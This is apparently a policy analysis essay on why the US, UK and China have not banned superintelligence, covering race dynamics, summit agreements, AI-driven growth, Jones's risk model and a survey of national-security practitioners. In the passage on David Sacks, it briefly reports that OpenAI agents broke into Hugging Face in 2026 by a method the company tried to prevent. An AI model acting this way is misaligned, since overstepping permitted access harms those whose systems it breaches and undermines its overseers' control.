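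The gap is much smaller for the AI models themselves. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Weaker chips have slowed China less than one might expect, probably because its developers can learn from published research and American models, and rent computing power abroad. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals three days before the Shenzhen summit.

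Both opponents and supporters of a pause cite America's lead over China in AI. Trump thinks a pause would throw the lead away, while a supporter can argue that the United States could stop for a while and still be ahead. A seven-month lead would be long enough for a short pause, and perhaps for a somewhat longer one if China has been moving quickly partly because it had American work to follow. It would not be long enough for a pause of several years, which the Sanders-Casar bill could bring.

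The size of the lead also affects how eager each government should be for a deal. In the two-country example, suppose that when both build, the leader comes out 5 ahead and the follower 5 behind. The follower then prefers mutual restraint at any level of risk, while the leader prefers it only if the risk of catastrophe is above 5%. This fits the contrast between Xi's tone and Trump's without assuming that either man cares more about safety.

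The United States has not always sought every advantage in its race with China. The administration has licensed sales of the H200 chip to China, though few buyers came forward and it has tightened other chip rules. The sales brought in money and arguably keep China dependent on American technology. But a government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other would have to think hard before selling its rival any useful chips. Officials seem to weigh the race against trade, and they could in principle weigh it against safety too.

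### What Trump and Xi agreed

By late November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The September summit produced their first agreements on AI, which were modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) listed two from the White House's fact sheet: a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. It was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose.

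The dialogue covers AI in general, so a headline about American and Chinese talks on superintelligence does not mean that the two countries are negotiating a prohibition. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' different names for it. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the term, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

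The Chinese government called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

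Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the arrangement came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

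In Shenzhen the leaders went slightly further. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump told NBC that both of them favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control the technology. The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

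None of these agreements requires either country to give up a capability it wants. An alert channel doesn't slow down either country's AI development, and neither army clearly wants to let a machine start a war unsupervised. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. A prohibition would directly restrict competition, so these easier agreements are only slight evidence that one is possible. But the talks do count against the most pessimistic version of the race argument, in which the two governments can't agree on anything about AI.

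### A ban that waits for China

The usual reply to the race argument is that each country should stop only if the other does. Hunt asked the British government to seek an international agreement, and pointed out that countries had agreed on treaties covering nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that month that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Brendan Steinhauser, who would not endorse the Sanders-Casar bill, had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence.

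In the two-country example, a reciprocal offer removes the 10% threshold. If America commits to doing whatever China does, and can see what China does in time to respond, China can no longer build alone. It must choose between mutual restraint, worth 0, and mutual building, worth −100*q*, and it should prefer restraint at any level of risk above zero. The offer works only if America can see what China is doing in time, which is why so much of the argument about treaties is about inspection.

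A reciprocal ban would also address most of Vance's and Fetterman's objections, because neither opposed limits that China would share. It would not address Trump's, because he rejects international control of AI and regulation that would bind China as much as the United States. He may expect China to cheat on any agreement. Another possible explanation is that the country in the lead has less to gain from a mutual halt than the one behind. Rivalry may also be only part of his reason, since his line about the industrial revolution suggests that he would want the growth even if China did not exist.

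The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more exposed to the race argument than a reciprocal ban would be, because its domestic pause does not depend on a treaty. Defending mandatory rules to reporters, Casar said that leaving companies to act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but an opponent worried about China could accept it and still want to delay the pause until there is a treaty.

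The best argument for the United States pausing first depends on how likely Chinese leaders think a catastrophe is. If they put the risk above 10%, then in the example they would rather hold back than build alone, and an American pause that they could see and rely on would be enough to stop them too. If they put it below 10%, the same pause would let them build superintelligence first. Nobody in Congress knows the Chinese estimate, and the American one can't replace it. A member could reasonably support the permanent ban and an immediate attempt at a treaty, but oppose a domestic pause that starts before the treaty does.

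The sponsors could test this when they reintroduce the bill in 2027 by adding a clause that delays the pause until China accepts an equivalent one. Members whose real objection is China would then have much less reason not to cosponsor the bill. If few more members signed on, that would suggest that most of those who declined had other reasons or doubted that anyone could check what China was doing.

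## How much does expected economic growth weigh?

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt called for a prohibition in the House of Lords, asking a British minister what plans the government had for "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". He tried to preempt an economic objection. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, he calls himself "no Luddite", points out that Britain ranks third in the world for AI investment, and says he understands why ministers do not want to seem to over-regulate.

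He also argued that an early rule can help an industry. In the 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two. Hunt, following Baroness Harding, thought the rule had settled public worries and given British embryology a competitive advantage. But the 14-day limit restricted researchers very little for decades, because they couldn't reach it. A ban on superintelligence would restrict valuable work as little only if most of that work were still allowed.

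Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, replied to Hunt's proposal without using the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". According to the official record, Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she praised AI's potential for science, public services and growth, described the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models, and declined to speculate about legislation. She ended with the government's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, which she called "the way that will keep us safest of all". She cited a sovereign AI unit that is investing over £500 million to help British start-ups, five "AI growth zones" to speed up data centre construction, more public computing power, and training in AI skills. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as dismissing Hunt's proposal,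 which is a fair reading, since she offered him neither a moratorium nor talks about one.

Lloyd mixed two arguments, that AI will make Britain richer and that a country with its own AI industry is safer because "it matters who influences and builds the models". The second would be a reason to keep building even if AI added nothing to growth, so her reply is weaker evidence of an economic motive than the list of investments makes it seem. Most of those investments would also continue under a moratorium, since Hunt wanted to stop only superintelligence, and start-ups, skills training and data centres can all serve AI that falls well short of it.

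Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, argued that restraint would help growth, because adoption will stall unless the public trusts that people control these systems. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, wanted the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress superintelligence, but she did not.

### What AI adds to the American economy

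The sums at stake are much larger in the United States. The six biggest cloud-computing companies will probably spend more than $850 billion on AI projects in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, nearly twice the second-quarter rate, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the BEA, the federal statistics agency. The agency had first estimated 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credited the increase to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending. Even in the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in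 third quarter*.

The effect of this spending on growth is easy to overstate because much of the equipment is imported. When an American company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP stays the same. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, estimates AI's contribution after subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported their results. In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of 2.1% growth. In the last quarter of 2025, it had added 0.75 points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after.

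AI spending and imports roughly cancelled out again in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), although its calculation omits the construction of data centres and power stations. At the high end, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment recently added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Officials can therefore cite an economist's figure to describe AI as either the main driver of the economy or a modest help to it.

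Some of the spending also displaces other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, observed that businesses in parts of the country could not find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025. If AI companies built less, some of their construction workers would build something else.

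The stock market depends on AI more heavily. In October, 41 AI-related companies made up about 49% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, according to *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026). That list is broad and includes eight electricity companies. Bloomberg's review of more than 70 pension funds, also reported by 凤凰网, found that about 44% of their shareholdings were in technology. Baker attributed much of the growth in consumer spending to households whose shares had gone up. A law that frightened investors could therefore hurt ordinary savers and shops within weeks, long before anyone learned whether superintelligence was possible.

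American officials who use these figures against a ban are surprisingly hard to find. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that when the 3.4% estimate came out on 29 October, Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well", but he did not connect this with limits on AI. The closest example is his promise to the United Nations not to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", which was more about what AI might become than what it adds to GDP now. Sanders's view that a slowdown is Trump's main worry fits that remark, but it is an opponent's interpretation.

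### Fear of losing investment, without lobbyists

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why officials might protect investment without talking about it. Private firms in a market economy decide for themselves whether to invest. A government can encourage them to invest but can't order them to. Jobs, tax revenue and politicians' chances of re-election depend on those decisions. If a new law makes some investment less profitable, firms invest less, and the politicians who passed the law take the blame for the lost jobs. Politicians learn to expect this and avoid such laws. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes reform automatically, without anyone making threats, so even a legislator who has never met a lobbyist will feel the pressure.

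The theory that legislators resist a ban because they fear losing investment is hard to test, since it predicts that they will resist even when companies don't lobby them. In the United States, AI companies also lobby and fund campaigns, so a legislator's refusal to back a ban could come from either that pressure or concern about growth. Better evidence would be a politician dropping a proposal after investment or share prices fell, in a place where the industry had not lobbied against it. If the theory is right, the states that rely most on AI investment should also be the first to back down.

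The week of the midterms was a partial test. Share prices had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years on 4 November, then lost about $3 trillion the next day, and Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, blamed fears that newly elected Democratic governors would pause data centres. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 1,800 points, according to CBS News' *Dow sheds more than 1,800 points as midterm results spur investor exodus* (2026). The sell-off was very close to the automatic punishment that Lindblom described, and it came before the new governors had done anything. However, Barrett (2026), in *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash*, reported a partial recovery on the Friday after a strong jobs report, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026) treated the cause of the selling as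 an open question.

If the theory is right, Democrats should have become more cautious after that week. There was little sign of this a month later, when the Associated Press still described the party as intent on preventing AI's worst harms. But talking about harms costs investors nothing, and most new governors take office only in January. The governors' first decisions on data centres will be more informative. Even those will be an imperfect guide to a ban on superintelligence, because they concern a policy that stops construction immediately, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would hurt share prices only to the extent that investors are already counting on superintelligence.

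Some of the earlier evidence goes against Lindblom. Governors Pritzker and Shapiro turned against data centres before the election because voters objected to having them nearby, although their states stood to lose the investment. Despite strong growth, the president's party lost both chambers of Congress five days after the 3.4% figure came out. Concern about AI and data centres helped to drive the vote, according to CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* (2026). The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business tends to lose political battles when the public feels confident about the economy, and to win them when it doesn't. On that view, a ban has its best chance during a boom, and a recession would make the pressure Lindblom described much stronger.

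The theory is also a weak explanation for inaction in the rest of the world. Most governments have no frontier AI company to scare away, yet none of them has banned superintelligence. Some may hope to attract AI investment, and others probably see no point in prohibiting something that nobody in their country could build.

Some of the investors want more oversight. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that Trump's resistance to it put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. If Trump had cared only about keeping these men investing, he could have given them some of the rules they asked for. But oversight is far milder than a ban, and their shareholders may be less keen on it than they are.

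### How much of the growth needs superintelligence?

Supporters of a ban say that specialised AI, built for particular tasks, would deliver most of the benefits. In the Lords debate, Lord Patel, an independent peer, opposed a moratorium partly because scientists need AI to work out how proteins cause and prevent disease. Lord Tarassenko had just cited AlphaFold, the system that made the breakthrough on protein folding, as AI that is superhuman at one narrow task. A ban on general superintelligence would not cover AlphaFold. The Bishop of Hereford favoured a moratorium and, in the same speech, welcomed AI in medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

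The growth that AI has brought so far does not depend on superintelligence either. Soto and colleagues found that it still comes mainly from investment, above all in software and computer equipment. In experiments, AI makes people faster at particular tasks, but as of July 2026 this had not clearly raised productivity across the economy. They expected any such effect to lag behind the investment, perhaps by years. Some companies, however, may be building on this scale because they expect superhuman systems to pay for it. If so, a ban would shrink the construction boom, even though today's products don't need such systems.

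Growth forecasts rarely separate specialised from general AI, but the source of the expected growth can indicate which kind it would require. A tool that makes existing work cheaper raises output, but the added growth ends once everyone is using it. Growth that stays fast for decades needs a steady supply of new ideas, which is limited by the number of capable researchers. The most optimistic forecasts assume that AI removes this limit by doing the research itself. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, imagined starting up "a million instances" of a very smart researcher. An AI that outdoes the best human researchers in every field would be superintelligent by almost any definition. A million human-level AIs might not be, but together they could be just as hard to control.

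So a ban on superintelligence would probably put the spectacular gains at risk but not the moderate ones. Lloyd's growth zones depend on the moderate gains, while Trump's comparison with the industrial revolution would hold only if growth came closer to the spectacular ones.

### Jones's model

How much danger would the spectacular gains be worth? Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked this out for a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in consumption. The best time to stop is when

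*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *c* is consumption per person and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, judging by what they pay to avoid small risks of death, and they consume about $40,000 a year. That makes *v* about 6 today. It goes up as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and need an extra dollar less.

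Jones set the growth rate *g* at 10%, about five times the usual American rate, and the risk *δ* at 1%, a figure he described as made up. With these numbers *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma).

| *γ* | Worth of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
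|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | a quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | an eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, the value of life rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. For it to rise by 4, consumption must grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving that long is about two thirds. When *γ* is 2, the value of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It rises by the same amount, from 6 to 10, when *c* reaches 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes only four and a half years at the same growth rate, so people stop taking the risk sooner.

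If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* drops to 5. The value of life is already higher than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever *γ* is. Doubling the made-up risk figure therefore cuts the recommended period of AI-driven growth from 40 years to zero.

Jones also considered a single gamble, which is closer to a decision about whether to allow superintelligence. Society either keeps growing at 2% a year or takes a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for 10% annual growth from then on. It should accept a risk of up to 35% if *γ* is close to 1, 4.9% if *γ* is 2, and 1.9% if *γ* is 3.

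Even infinite consumption, delivered at once, raises the limit on acceptable risk only to 7.1% when *γ* is 2. A person's well-being is then 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7 however large their consumption, *c*, becomes. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a one-in-seven risk to reach 7. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which, with Jones's other assumptions, halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

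Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than money does, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% with *γ* at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with *γ* at 3. An official defending superintelligence would therefore have a stronger argument in curing cancer than in raising GDP.

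But Jones compared powerful AI with an economy without it, while a ban on superintelligence would leave specialised AI in place. If specialised AI could raise growth to 4% by itself, then with *γ* at 2, his equation would put the acceptable risk of using superintelligence to reach 10% at 2.4%, half the original figure. If specialised AI could also halve the death rate, superintelligence would add only the extra growth, and the limit would fall from 29% to about 2%. The case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on whether the big medical advances need superintelligence. AlphaFold suggests that some of them don't, though predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller advance than doubling the human lifespan.

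Jones pointed out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also rules out everyone who might have lived later, so they would accept less risk. In the model, giving more weight to future people can either lower or raise the highest acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, that limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises from about 30% to 91% if AI makes them longer, because every later generation would benefit.

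The model also implies that rich people should accept less risk than poor people, and rich countries less than poor ones, because the rich have more to lose and need money less. The seven-country survey supports this only in part. The publics most in favor of safety were in rich countries, but high-status respondents favored it less than everyone else. Jones suggested that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, and the same could be true of successful politicians, who chose a career in which losing is common.

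### The cost of waiting

A pause, or a ban that ends once superintelligence is safe, would delay the growth instead of giving it up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled such a delay for a leading AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path later than planned. Because its computing power keeps growing, that path then takes up a smaller share of it, and the company can spend the rest on more safety research. In the model, no milestone may arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot catch up.

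In Gan's main scenario, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's AI over five years. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is unusually worried about AI, and people who start with a lower estimate would expect to gain less by waiting. The 8% assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. If it were as productive as Gan's central estimate, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers would lose about 4% of the value over five years under the version of the plan with the smallest loss.

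These losses are small relative to the large reduction in risk, but they look much larger over a shorter period. In the main scenario, customers get nothing from the company for the first two years, because all the computing power that development does not need goes into safety. Members of the House of Representatives face re-election every two years, so those who voted for such a plan at the start of a term would have to defend that entire loss before customers had recovered any of it.

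## Do officials doubt that superintelligence is near?

A legislator who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or will never exist, has little reason to give up even a small amount of economic growth to prevent it. Several officials have expressed such doubts, but they doubted different things, and some of their doubts are poor reasons to vote against a ban.

People who think superintelligence is impossible should find a ban on it pointless but nearly harmless, because no company could do what it forbids. They could still object to the rest of the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause work on large systems that companies can already build. People who think superintelligence is possible but distant have a reason to wait, but should become more willing to act as the expected date gets closer.

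Others think the timing is too uncertain to legislate on. But that uncertainty includes the chance that superintelligence arrives early, which weakens the case for delay. Suppose an official's best guess is 2040, with a 10% chance of superintelligence before 2030, and a ban takes three years to pass and set up. If the official waits until 2037 to start, there is at least a 10% chance that the ban will come too late.

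Some also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the power of their technology to attract investors. That is a reason to discount the companies' warnings, but not to ignore the same warnings from people with no financial stake in AI.

### Two British answers, eight days apart

On 26 January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. This is the closest a British minister has come to calling it impossible, and she was only describing other people's disagreement. She also said the AI Security Institute had seen AI capabilities rise sharply over 18 months, thought further growth "almost certain", and was tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control.

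A Liberal Democrat peer complained that the government had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but 18 months later had not even published a consultation. The minister replied that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions of Parliament.

On 3 February, in an exchange republished by Parallel Parliament, Lord Leong, answering for the same government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, took him to mean the next couple of years and asked when regulation would come. Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive. Lord Tarassenko cited a new international scientific report, which had found that general-purpose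 AI was improving faster than anticipated, and asked for an expert commission on superintelligence. Leong answered by describing the AI Security Institute's existing tests.

In eight days the government went from questioning whether superintelligence was achievable to mentioning that it might be four years away, but its policy did not change. This is only slight evidence about motive, because governments rarely change policy in a week and both ministers were reporting what others thought. Still, Leong did not need doubts about timing to justify waiting, because he could cite innovation and competitiveness.

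Lord Ranger, an opposition Conservative, was the firmest sceptic that day. He said most experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He then discussed the trouble small British AI firms have winning government contracts. A legislator who knows little about AI could not easily choose between Leong's experts and Ranger's.

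### From "overhyped" to "whoever wins"

In Washington, the most detailed statement of doubt came from David Sacks in August 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his argument that the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself and leave all its competitors behind. Sacks also wrote that models needed people to prompt them and check their work, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

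Sacks's first point, about whether one company will dominate, has little bearing on whether superintelligence will arrive, since five companies that keep overtaking one another could all build it. His second point was about the models of 2025, and later events have weakened it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not set their own ultimate goal, since people had assigned them the task, but they chose a method that nobody had asked for and that the company had tried to prevent.

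By January 2026, Sacks was warning that too much pessimism could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Someone can believe both that AGI is overhyped and that the race matters, since ordinary AI is valuable too. But believing that the race matters is a reason to resist limits, however near or far off superintelligence is.

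That spring the administration treated one AI system as a serious danger. Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to a powerful new model, Claude Mythos, and wanted to raise the number to 120. The White House opposed the expansion for security reasons, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. It would have had little reason to object if it thought claims about the model's abilities were just marketing. But it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both these companies and the government, and the dispute was about a model that already existed.

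Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He added that he worried about failing to "win AI", and said America was about a year ahead of China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

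Trump became more emphatic over the following days. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked the industry to slow down, he answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world" and called concerns about AI a hoax (Kobie, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*, 2026).

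Trump denied that AI is dangerous, which is different from denying that superintelligence is close. He came closest to a claim about timing on 21 September, when he insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, as paraphrased in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). In the same remarks he promised to speed AI up. If someone sees almost no risk of catastrophe, believing that superintelligence is near makes building it more attractive.

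In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the force's name does not show that the administration is preparing for superintelligence in the usual sense.

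Truthdig's opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as dangerous in itself. This is a critic's reading, but it fits Trump's September remarks better than doubt that superintelligence is near.

### Are the warnings sales talk?

Officials and commentators have dismissed the warnings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. One is to call the people giving them ideologues. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money, for building an "AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo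 (2026), who obtained the memo, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser outside the White House wrote it, and that it placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the foundation of the movement. Amodei has denied being a member.

The other explanation is money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Kobie noted a suspicion that talk of superintelligence was meant to raise the share price, let AI companies regulate themselves or hold back competitors. But if Amodei believes in the danger, he is not just inventing it to sell shares.

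The financial explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), adding that senior people voice more fear in private than to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A sceptic could discount his view because he still works there, but it is harder to discount that of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely and called a 10% risk "not unreasonable".

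Sincere people can be wrong, so none of this proves that the warnings are correct. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher with no obvious reason to protect the companies, said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

Outside checks on the companies' claims are more useful than guesses about sincerity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence, and had overlooked one way research might accelerate substantially. In November METR found that Anthropic's next risk report, from August, had understated the acceleration. A company inflating its progress should have overstated the acceleration. But a company might overstate its progress to investors and understate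 it in safety documents, where a faster pace would bring stricter obligations.

Officials have sometimes acted as if the warnings might be true. Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's claims as a "doom loop" and trusted the free market and cooperation with government to limit any harm.

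### What security practitioners expect

Most officials have never said publicly when they think superintelligence might arrive. The best evidence of what people like them think in private comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

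The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and earlier respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. About a third took part. The researchers acknowledged that the sample probably includes too many people who already think AI is important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, supported the work financially, so readers have reason to look at the detailed answers rather than the headlines.

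About 87% of respondents were serving or had served in the US government. The researchers did not publish how many still serve, but one of them, Bridget Williams, said at the launch that many do (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). About 16 had worked in or for Congress, including staff and employees of support agencies. The survey therefore better reflects the views of officials who advise on AI than those of the legislators who would vote on a ban.

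The median respondent expected systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and systems that significantly surpass humans in all domains by 2038. Twenty respondents, under a fifth, said such superintelligence would never happen. But 2038 is six House elections away, so a member who shares the median view could easily leave the problem to a successor.

The respondents were more worried than that date might suggest. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) wrongly gave 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. About a quarter of respondents (26%) saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million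 people before 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The researchers also asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents said less than 1%, which was the most common answer, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% were too unsure to name a figure. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above the level they would accept.

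That result is weaker than it looks. Only 56 people answered both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers, and nine of the 34 picked the same range for both questions, so their estimate could have been slightly below their limit. The 25 who clearly thought the risk too high were 45% of those who answered both. Even so, it is striking that so many people with careers in national security, where accepting risks is routine, thought this one excessive.

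Their policy preferences were much more moderate than their fears. On speed versus safety in AI development, 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 10% would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination closest to superintelligence, but not prioritising it is a much weaker position than wanting to ban it. Sixty-one percent supported arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. International coordination ranked last among ways to prevent a catastrophe, well behind testing and technical safeguards.

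Most of these people expected superintelligence and many feared it, yet they were almost evenly split between favoring speed and favoring safety. Believing that superintelligence is coming evidently does not make someone want to stop it. The researchers did not publish whether those who expected it soonest were also the most cautious, which would be a more direct test.

Some respondents rejected the question. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote, using ASI to mean artificial superintelligence. Several thought companies bend the definitions to attract investment. Others worried that a government with few experts of its own has to rely on industry to tell it what is hype.

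### How the forecasts moved

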